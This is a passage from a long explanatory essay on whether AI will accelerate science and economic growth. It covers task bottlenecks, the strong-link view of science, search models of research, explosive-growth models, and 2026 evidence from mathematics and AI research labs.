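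The boost to growth could fade quickly. Suppose ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones and Tonetti assume, productivity grows at 2% a year, and AI then makes research 2.25 times as effective overnight. Growth would jump to 4.5%, but it would fall to about 2.4% after 20 years and eventually return to 2%. Productivity would end up permanently 31% higher than without the AI improvement. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the gain from permanently doubling the growth rate. Further improvements in AI could temporarily raise growth again.

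Jones calls a more modest scenario "economically meaningful AI". If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 47 times as high, instead of about 15 times. Infinite skill at half of the non-labour tasks would produce this 1.44-fold acceleration. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, a single improvement of that size would not sustain the faster growth for 150 years. AI would have to keep taking over tasks or keep getting better at them.

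### The double bottleneck

AI may speed up research in one field without doing much for the economy, because the economy combines the results of many fields, and these may also depend closely on one another. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy.

If AI speeds up research in only some industries, overall growth will gradually fall back towards the pace of the others, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. To keep the whole economy growing much faster, AI would have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of research fields, including those that serve slow-moving industries such as construction and education.

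Jones suggests that health works similarly, since a person needs every vital organ. Suppose five diseases each cause a fifth of all deaths, and the risk of dying is the same at every age. Curing one of them would lengthen the average life by a quarter, because the other four would remain. The real gain would be smaller, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. An AI that made cancer research ten times as fast could save a great many lives and still raise average lifespan far less than the tenfold speedup might suggest.

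### Measuring the tasks in a field

The model's most important input, the share of research tasks that machines do, is also one of the hardest to measure. Jones assumes that the share is half but offers no measurement to support this. The share also depends on how finely someone divides the work, since a waiter's job could count as one task or three. The ceilings partly avoid this problem because they need only shares of spending. But laboratories record what they spend on salaries and equipment, and rarely what they spend on choosing a hypothesis or repairing a failed experiment. Even for AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they would limit progress.

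Jones proposes using AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, to fill this gap. Researchers would first choose an outcome and list the tasks it requires. They would then measure what AI and people each achieve per dollar on every task, and count the tasks AI does more cheaply. They could also estimate θ for that field by varying the effort on individual tasks and measuring how the outcome changes.

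PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, shows how detailed such a list can be. It tests whether an AI system can replicate 20 machine learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 separately graded pieces. The best system at the time managed 21% of them. Replication is only part of research, though, because the original scientists have already chosen a question and found a method that works.

An ordinary test score can also mislead, because it is an arithmetic mean. A score of 98% is very good in a mathematics exam, but a rocket with 98% of its parts working may not fly. Jones therefore recommends averaging the scores in a way that reflects how much one failure damages the whole. This wouldn't help with tasks that a benchmark omits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two examples from AI research: researchers often have to work towards ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to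 learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Only one, carrying out experiments, is mainly physical. They judged from published examples that future AI could speed up the eight cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and experiments by up to 25 times. These figures can't be used directly in the model, because they measure speed rather than cost and because many of the examples are claims by the systems' developers. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI could greatly accelerate the design or execution of experiments, but thought large gains were plausible in writing and publishing papers.

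One example in the review is a protein-engineering project in which AI chose the experiments and an automated laboratory ran them. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that the project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with six to twelve months by the usual methods. The project's scientists estimated that better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

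## The case that science depends on its best results, not its weakest

Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks that all contribute to one outcome. In a 2023 essay, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that science as a whole is instead a "strong-link problem", in which the best work drives progress and the worst does little harm. This is close to what Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule.

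### Mastroianni's argument

Food safety is a weak-link problem because one poisonous meal can kill, so it makes sense for inspectors to set minimum standards. American rules, for example, limit how many frozen asparagus spears may carry beetle eggs. Music is a strong-link problem because listeners play what they like best and never hear most of the bad songs. Requiring musicians to get a licence before releasing a recording would keep out a lot of bad music, but also most of the great music. Venture capital is similar, since an investor can lose money on many start-ups and still profit if one of them becomes worth a billion dollars.

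Mastroianni groups science with music. Chemists gave up phlogiston, physicists the luminiferous ether, and biologists the idea that sperm contain tiny people. Current theories are much better than a random sample of past ones, which Mastroianni takes as a sign that good ideas outlast bad ones.

If science depends on its best results, much of science policy has the wrong aim. By Mastroianni's figures, scientists spend about 15,000 person-years a year on peer review. Reviewers are less likely to approve work that is novel, risky or interdisciplinary, so they stop some of the best research along with the worst. Mastroianni also sees little point in large projects that repeat a batch of published experiments and report that, say, only 36% of them replicate. He compares this to picking novels off a shelf and finding that only 36% are good, which would not harm literature. Rubin (2023) lends this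 some support. His list of questionable practices among people who study science includes calling a replication rate "too low" without specifying an acceptable one.

Mastroianni concedes that bad ideas waste time and money, that frauds can mislead people for a while, and that a better theory may take longer than a lifetime to win. In reply to readers, he also says that understanding the world is a strong-link problem, but accepts that making sure everyone believes the right things is a weak-link one.

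His evidence that gatekeeping has damaged science is weaker. The US government spends about ten times as much on science as it did in 1956, after inflation, yet research has become less disruptive. Several Nobel laureates have said that the present system would have stopped their work or a colleague's. Peter Higgs thought he would not get an academic job today, and Sydney Brenner said that Frederick Sanger, who won the chemistry prize twice, would not survive today because he went so long between important papers. But these accounts are about people who succeeded, so we can't tell from them how many slow or unusual researchers the older system supported without result. Falling returns to research also have another explanation, from economists' models of search.

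The forum post *A model of strong link science and peer review* tries to make the argument more precise. In its model, impact rises slowly with a project's quality at first and then very steeply, so a few projects account for most of the total. The post concludes that perfectly filtering out the worst half of projects would barely change average impact. That is wrong if funders spend the savings on other projects that pass the filter. Suppose one project in 100 produces 100 units of impact and the rest produce nothing. Removing 50 failures leaves the total at 100, but replacing them with 50 projects that pass the same filter doubles the expected total to 200. A good filter is therefore very valuable when a few projects produce most of the impact. The case against peer review must depend on Mastroianni's other claims, that reviewers are expensive and often reject the wrong work. If reviewers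 approved half of all projects but only 40% of the great ones, 100 funded projects would produce an expected 80 units, compared with 100 units without review.

### Research as a series of draws

Long before this debate, economists had studied problems in which only the best result counts. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. He treated each possible technology as a closed box with an unknown prize. Opening a box costs money and takes time, and the department keeps only the largest prize it finds, since it needs only one way to make the product.

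In Weitzman's example, the alpha technology costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first and turn to alpha only if omega fails. This plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

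The general rule gives each box a reservation price, z. This is the sure prize that would leave the department indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If delay costs nothing, z solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box, X is the prize and E means the expected value. The department opens boxes in descending order of z and stops when its best prize exceeds the z of every unopened box. Only prizes above z affect the formula, so how badly a project might fail has no bearing on when to try it. Of two projects with the same cost and average prize, the riskier one should generally come first. This is the formal case for Mastroianni's preference for variance, although in the alpha and omega example the right order is worth less than 1%.

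Weitzman listed many ways real research differs from the model. For example, laboratories work on several projects at once and use what they learn from one in the next. Weitzman also saw that the rule may fail if a project yields part of its reward before the search ends, a limit that *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) discusses. This happens constantly in science, because people use findings while others are still looking for better ones.

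Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) applied the same idea to a whole economy. Researchers draw techniques at random from a fixed distribution and can patent one only if it beats the best so far. As the best improves, beating it takes more draws, so the economy needs ever more researchers to produce a constant flow of patents. This fitted American data for the previous three decades, when the number of industrial researchers grew dramatically but domestic patent applications hardly rose. In this model, research would have become less productive per scientist even without peer review.

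### How much better the best of many ideas is

Charles Jones (2022) shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after K independent draws in such a search, the next draw has about a 1/K chance of beating them all, whatever the distribution. After 1,000 ideas, for example, the next has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being the best so far.

How much the record improves depends on the upper tail of the distribution. In a normal distribution, which describes things like adult height, extreme values are very rare, and each new record tends to beat the last by a smaller amount. In a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x falls only as x^(−β), and a new record beats the old one by the same percentage on average, however high the old one was. The exponential distribution lies between the two.

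| Ideas evaluated | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 155 |

(Each entry is the expected value of the best idea, in standard deviations above the average idea.)

For the normal distribution, the first two entries are half the expected gap between the best and worst draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives this gap as 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. The entries for larger samples use a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). For large K, the best draw grows with the square root of log K for the normal distribution, with log K for the exponential, and with K^(1/β) for the Pareto.

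The three distributions look almost the same after ten draws, so a small sample isn't enough to tell which one describes a field. After a million draws, the best idea from the Pareto distribution is more than 30 times as far above average as the best idea from the normal distribution.

Economists disagree about which tail the distribution of ideas has. Kortum needed a Pareto distribution to explain steady growth in productivity. Charles Jones shows that a thin tail can also explain it if researchers evaluate combinations of existing ideas, because the number of combinations grows so fast. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and 20 make more than a million. Patent counts offer a way to compare the two explanations, because with a heavy tail a constant number of valuable new ideas each year is enough for steady growth, whereas with a thin tail each improvement is small and the number has to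 keep rising. Jones reports that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which favours thin tails. But Kortum saw little trend in domestic patents in the United States, France, Germany or Britain up to 1990, and noted that American patents would show a clear rise if the count included foreign inventors. Patent counts seem to depend too much on the period and on which patents are included to settle the matter.

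### A million machine-made ideas

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) applies Jones's result to AI, treating generating ideas faster as taking more draws. Based on the figures in the table, going from 1,000 ideas to a million would put the best one 1.5 times as far above the average if quality is normally distributed, twice as far if the distribution is exponential, and 11 times as far if it is Pareto.

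However, a draw in Jones's model is an idea that someone has evaluated. If an AI system writes a million hypotheses and a laboratory tests 100 of them at random, the number of draws, K, is 100. In a 1998 paper that Jones builds on, Weitzman found that possible combinations of ideas are so numerous that the limit on growth is people's capacity to process them. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations were useless, like "chicken ice cream".

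Someone therefore has to choose, and imperfect judgement loses much of the benefit of a larger pool. Suppose quality is normally distributed and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it. On average, the idea with the highest score is only half as far above the mean as the best idea in the pool. This judge's choice from a million ideas would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, slightly worse than a perfect judge's choice from 100. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 would improve the choice from 100 ideas as much as enlarging the pool to nearly 20,000. This makes AI's skill at judging ideas more important than the number it can produce, at least where the distribution of quality has thin tails.

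### When people build on bad results

Readers' most common objection to Mastroianni's essay was that people do not ignore bad science. Several cited Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent study linking vaccination to autism, which contributed to repeated health crises. Others mentioned policies based on psychology experiments that later failed to replicate, and common drugs prescribed on weak evidence. In Weitzman's model, a searcher who makes a bad draw loses only the fee for opening the box. A false medical finding can also injure people who act on it, and Mastroianni's distinction between science and science communication does not remove that harm.

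Mastroianni's critics partly agree with him about journals. In *To understand the replication crisis*, Gelman (2015) argues that publication thresholds fail to filter out badly designed studies. But he concludes that failed replications matter a great deal, because they expose errors that journals let through. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because someone could abolish review before publication and spend the time testing the results that other people rely on.

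*Drowning in junk science* (2025) describes a kind of study that more statistical checking would not save, because the design was poor from the start. A sincere researcher starts with a vague idea, runs an experiment and finds some p-values to support the claim. In the search model, such a study doesn't really open a box, so a thousand of them may add almost nothing to the number of draws.

Choosing the most impressive result also favours exaggerated ones. Sensible Medicine's *Non random and intentional errors* lists three sources of error: trying analyses until one looks significant, ignoring how rare true effects are, and publishing mainly positive findings. Because these errors are not random, they may not cancel out as papers accumulate.

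The objection most directly about weak links concerns shared tools. In *Science is a strong-link problem* (2025), an online discussion of the essay, a working scientist described the "bread work" of validating techniques and maintaining databases. An error in a database can undermine every study by researchers who use it without knowing its limits. Another reader argued that brilliant researchers depend on a rising baseline of mathematics, instruments and engineering, without which even Leonardo da Vinci could only sketch machines in notebooks.

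### Many chains at once

Both views can be right, because a project is a chain and a field is a set of projects. Suppose each project has five stages, each stage succeeds half the time, and failures are independent. One project succeeds with a probability of 1/32, about 3%. But if a field runs 100 such projects and needs only one success, its chance is

1 − (31/32)^100 ≈ 96%

Perfecting one stage doubles each project's chance to 1/16 and raises the field's chance to 99.8%. Doubling the number of projects to 200 instead also gives 99.8%. The bad stage is a serious problem for someone working on a single project, but a field that can add projects cheaply can get the same benefit without repairing it.

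The weak stage matters much more in a field with few projects. With ten projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%, and either perfecting a stage or doubling the number of projects raises it to about 47%. Few countries could build ten more particle accelerators to make up for an unreliable one.

The result changes when projects share a tool. Suppose one of the five stages is a database that all 100 projects use, and there is a 50% chance that it is sound. The field's chance of a success is then just under 50%, and adding more projects cannot raise it above 50%. Making sure the database is sound raises the chance to 99.8%. This example makes the scientist's point about bread work precise.

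Stages can also make it harder to decide which project to try next. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) considers a funding agency that can fund some projects only after others. The agency might have to choose between a long line of research that will probably give a moderately interesting result and a shorter, riskier one that could lead to a major discovery. The paper finds the best strategy when the lines of research branch like a tree.

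So far, every project that survives the early stages can enter the last one. Often only some can, as when a company has several promising drugs but can afford only a few trials. Of the 100 independent projects, about six survive the first four stages on average. If only three of the survivors, chosen at random, can enter the fifth, the chance of at least one success falls from 96% to 86.5%. Doubling the number of projects raises it to only 87.5%, and a million projects would do no better, because three attempts with a 50% chance each will all fail one time in eight.

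Extra ideas help if someone can tell which of those that reach the last stage are likely to pass it. Suppose half of them have an 80% chance of passing and the other half have a 20% chance, so the average is still 50%.

| How the three places are filled | 100 projects | 200 projects | Unlimited projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 86.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| By a judge who can tell the two kinds apart | 94.5% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

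(Each entry is the chance of at least one success.)

With 100 projects, the judge sometimes has too few good candidates to fill the places, and another 100 projects supply the missing candidates. Without the judge, those extra projects add one percentage point. A fourth place in the last stage would then help far more, because when there are plenty of survivors, each additional place halves the chance that every attempt fails.

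## The case that automation will remove the weak links

Mastroianni thinks science can mostly ignore its weak links. People who expect AI to bring very fast growth tend to think weak links matter but will not last, because AI will take over those tasks too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call bottlenecks "an important feature of the economics of AI" in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of one of the more optimistic growth models. They disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly about the numbers that go into the formulas.

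Dominic Coey takes a similar position in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Coey finds Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth very reasonable, but doubts that it will make AI optimists reconsider. A growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised the model's basic parts, none of which is specific to AI. Coey proposes several changes, but admits that building a model that includes them would be far harder.

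### How soon the last tasks fall

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% in a year. They use a CES formula with σ below 1 to check whether weak links would prevent this. They assume that all workers and equipment can move to the tasks AI doesn't do, as Benjamin Jones does for a laboratory's budget. If AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, output rises 100-fold when σ is ½, and still rises 27-fold when σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's ceiling would allow only a tenfold rise when σ is ½, because it leaves workers and equipment where they were.

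Even a 100-fold rise is explosive only if it comes quickly. It would take about 18 years at 30% a year, but spread evenly over 80 years it would mean growth of only 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. They add that growth would be uneven, because the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable.

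Suppose machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year and do them for free, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is ½, growth speeds up as fewer human tasks remain.

| Share of today's tasks that people still do | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 5% | 56% |

Charles Jones also expects the large gains to come late. But in one example from Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so they never automate all of them. Growth in that example would stay at 3.5% a year rather than explode.

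In Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines' share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If it keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 100% in about 2052. If machines instead take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, a rate that fits the same two figures, people will still do about 12% of tasks in 2052. We can't tell from data on the first 81% of tasks which pattern the rest will follow.

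The blogger Peter McCluskey accepts the curve as a description of the past but thinks AI has broken the pattern. Earlier machines did one task each. McCluskey thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began applying what they learned on one task to others, and that the economic data end too early to show the effect. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at any of the hard tasks Jones and Tonetti give as examples, such as rewiring a renovated building, that the economy needs for growth.

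The evidence for such speed is much stronger for computer work than for physical work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that AI models now finish software tasks that would take a professional a full day. McCluskey expects physical work to follow, because robots' software can now learn and most of what remains is ordinary hardware engineering. That may be right, but Moravec's paradox is a reason not to infer manual skill from coding skill. Even in software, completing more tasks need not lead to more finished products. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms that shipped no more software even though their developers wrote much more code.

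Some tasks may also be slow to automate because machines lack the data to learn them. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy that produces data as it works, with data from one task partly useful for others. Even when machines eventually take over every task, the human share of tasks shrinks as a power law, which is slower in the long run than Jones and Tonetti's curve. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, reaching 1% would take ten times as long as reaching 10%. Yet once the model lets capital accumulate, growth becomes explosive despite the slow automation of the last tasks, while wages stagnate.

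### Workers that investment can buy

In most growth models, investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of workers. AI that could replace workers would change this, because some output could be invested in more AI workers, which would produce more output. Coey suggests adding these "digital workers" to Jones and Tonetti's model as a separate input with its own investment.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap such workers would have to be. They assumed that output is proportional to labour^0.7 × capital^0.3, with no improvement in technology at all. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

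$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is here the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, saving a fifth of output would be enough, which many countries have done. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also a serious estimate, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Hardware has become cheaper since then, which helps the argument. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, however, and it works only if AI can do the whole of an average worker's job. AI workers that could do only part of it would soon run into the ceiling.

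New ideas strengthen this feedback, because everyone can use the same idea at once. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can produce about twice as much with its existing ideas and also do more research. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth would explode even if a 1% increase in every physical input raised output by only 0.68%. Land and energy would eventually stop this growth, but by their figures the sun supplies about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and cities cover only 1.5% of habitable land. Output could grow roughly a hundredfold before reaching those limits, so they might end an explosion but not prevent it.

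Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also say weak links could plausibly block it if people keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is about a third. In their formula, output would then rise at most eightfold, even if every worker moved to the remaining tasks.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that explosive growth requires far less automation. In their model, AI speeds up research on software, computer chips and everything else. Progress in each area helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when AI takes over 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating chip research matters more than automating the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has historically suffered less from diminishing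 returns.

The 13% figure depends on setting σ to 1, which assumes there are no weak links. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks and the number of AI workers rises a thousandfold, while everything else stays the same. With σ = 1, output rises 2.5-fold, and another thousandfold increase in AI workers brings the total rise in output to sixfold. With σ = ½, the first increase raises output by 15% and the second adds almost nothing.

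Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Their most striking result, an explosion within six years, assumes that AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and it also leaves out bottlenecks. Korinek, one of the four, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did the research at the University of Virginia.

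In their review of this literature, Korinek and Philip Trammell are more cautious about research. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth across the models they consider. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough by itself.

### Ways round a weak link

People can sometimes do without a weak link instead of improving it, as the electrical industry did when it replaced Edison's system with alternating current. AI might find many more ways to do this. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forecast that automated AI engineers would soon be "solving all the remaining bottlenecks". In the CES formula, dropping a task raises output exactly as much as perfecting it, since either way the task no longer limits output. Dropping it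 has the practical advantage that nobody has to build a machine that can do it.

Jones and Tonetti's history already includes many detours around weak links, though, because they count inventions such as the tractor as better ways of doing old tasks. The economy grew about 2% a year with the help of such inventions. For growth to be much faster, AI would have to find detours more quickly than engineers did, or find them where engineers failed.

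Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. If people and AI do the weakest tasks together, better AI makes people faster at the work that holds everything else back. For instance, a doctor could see more patients if AI wrote the notes. But once the notes take no time, the examination still takes time, so improving the note-writing further won't let the doctor see more patients. Joint work only postpones the limit unless AI also keeps speeding up the person's own part.

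Weak links should also attract investment, since Baumol's cost disease makes improving a lagging task increasingly profitable. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has no way to direct research at such tasks, because a single stock of ideas raises productivity everywhere. The model does include part of the effect, since Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. Coey does not discuss a drawback of automation: as machines take over more tasks, they can leave less capital for each one, according to a Princeton summary of one of Jones and Tonetti's talks. Even a strong incentive can take decades to work, as it did in the English cotton industry.

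Another doubt is whether estimates of σ, which come from machines that could do only some tasks, would apply to a machine that could do anything. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates for the United States that range from 0.45 to 0.87. In their formula, perfecting 90% of tasks would then multiply output by between 66 and about 50 million. The upper figure is absurd, and they warn that treating AI as infinitely productive exaggerates the gains when σ is near 1. Coey raises the same doubt about how the model treats research. AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose what to test, so that each dollar of research yields more, but Coey's evidence so far is anecdotal.

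AI might not change σ between tasks, though. An aeroplane needs both wings and engines whether people or robots build it. If AI could do every task, the tasks would still depend on each other, but none would have to wait for a person. McCluskey makes this point, and expects weak links after 2030 to be things like energy instead of human labour. So the argument about σ also depends largely on how many tasks AI can do, and how soon.

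### Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics has almost no physical steps, so Benjamin Jones's model predicts very large gains there once AI is good enough. Those gains arrived in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Anthropic's AI model Claude found the proof. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he put it in a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

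The proof is 17 million lines long, and someone reading a line every second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify an argument step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) certified it the next day. This removed a weak link, because the proof did not have to wait for a human referee.

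Other famous problems were solved within three months. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a five-page counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the result.

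These results are strong evidence that AI can take over most of the work in a field within a few years, at least if the field requires no physical work. They are much weaker evidence about σ. If AI perfected tasks worth 99% of a field's budget, the maximum speedup in progress would be 10,000-fold with σ at ½ and more than 300-fold with σ at 0.2. Even someone who believes in strong weak links should therefore have expected a burst of proofs. The companies also chose which problems to attack and had an incentive to publicise their successes, so a list of solved problems can't show how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving.

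Whether mathematics still has weak links also depends on what mathematicians want from it. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (September 2026) accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. If understanding is the goal, someone still has to read the proof, find out why it works and explain it to others.

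Some mathematicians and computer scientists already spend their time this way. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. AI may speed up this stage as well. Five days after Alpöge's release, a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People may still not understand the shorter proof, but it gives them a better place to start.

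### AI research

The argument for fast growth relies most on AI research, because AI that improves AI could help automate the remaining tasks sooner. Most AI research takes place on computers, but it also needs experiments, which can require a lot of computing power.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the lab's internal index of AI ability had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

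The 88% may not be a tight limit, because it doesn't show how much human time each of those code changes still takes. Suppose all changes once took people equally long, and AI has removed all human work from the other 12%. If the 88% still take as long as before, coding is only 14% faster. If AI has also cut the human time on each of them by nine-tenths, coding is about 11 times as fast.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in late November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim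 that the process runs by itself.

Both accounts could be accurate, because AI might help a lab release models sooner without making their abilities improve faster over the long run. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the lab's own products, and an executive's impression is weaker evidence than an index, even an internal one. To separate AI's help from the effect of extra computing power, the lab would have to compare similar teams working with and without AI.

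Deciding which experiments to run, often called research taste, seemed likely to remain a human task for longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists it among its model's omissions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task, and this measure of AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks are a small sample, and none involves setting a laboratory's direction for years, but the result is direct evidence against treating taste as a permanent weak link.

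If AI does both the thinking and the coding, computing power may be the next weak link. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists it with energy, data and human decisions among the things that could prevent runaway self-improvement. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on computing power for experiments, σ is ½, and it can't get more chips. Even an unlimited number of free AI researchers would only double its rate of progress. But if their better taste also let them get 2.3 times as much out of each chip, progress could become 4.6 times as fast. Better taste would loosen this limit too, for as long as it kept improving.

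Researchers who expect rapid acceleration think that software can improve a lot while running on the chips companies already have. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, the resulting software explosion would fit more than three years of progress at the recent rate into one year. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could keep progress accelerating at about 50%. Its estimates are about 65% for feedback from better chip technology and 80% for feedback from producing more chips. Davidson works at Forethought, so the two papers' estimates are not independent.

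Past data don't easily show how much computing power matters. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year since 2012. For much of that time, researchers were improving algorithms with a rapidly growing supply of chips, and nobody knows how well they would have done with a fixed supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for surveys and field experiments inside AI companies. A company could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much slower the teams with less were.

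## How strongly tasks depend on one another: the evidence

Experiments inside AI companies could measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, in AI research. For science and the wider economy, economists have had to infer σ from less direct evidence, such as citations and company spending. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to different beliefs about weak links.

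Modest differences in σ greatly change the possible gains from AI. The first two rows of the table show the gains if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that take a third of all spending, calculated with the ceiling formulas from the earlier sections. The last two rows show the share of spending AI would have to cover before a tenfold gain became possible.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
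|---|---|---|---|
| Output multiple, if other inputs stay where they are | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Output multiple, if the money saved moves to the remaining tasks | 1.78 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Share of spending AI must cover for a tenfold gain, other inputs staying put | 99.5% | 90% | 54% |
| Share of spending AI must cover for a tenfold gain, money moving | 80% | 68% | 44% |

AI could transform a field by doing about half of its work if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.75, but it would have to do nearly all of it if σ is 0.3.

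### Scientific teams

The most direct evidence about research comes from *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, 2019), which uses 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents to study how the citation impact of joint work depends on the people who do it.

They first needed to know how good each person was. Many scientists rarely publish alone, so Ahmadpoor and Jones followed people through their networks of collaborators. They gave each person an index, a, for the impact that person's solo work would typically have, and assumed that a team of n people has an expected impact of

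βₙ · ((a₁^θ + a₂^θ + … + aₙ^θ)/n)^(1/θ)

This is the power mean again, multiplied by a term, βₙ, for the general advantage of working in a team of size n. For each field, they estimated the indices, team advantages and exponent that together best fitted the citations.

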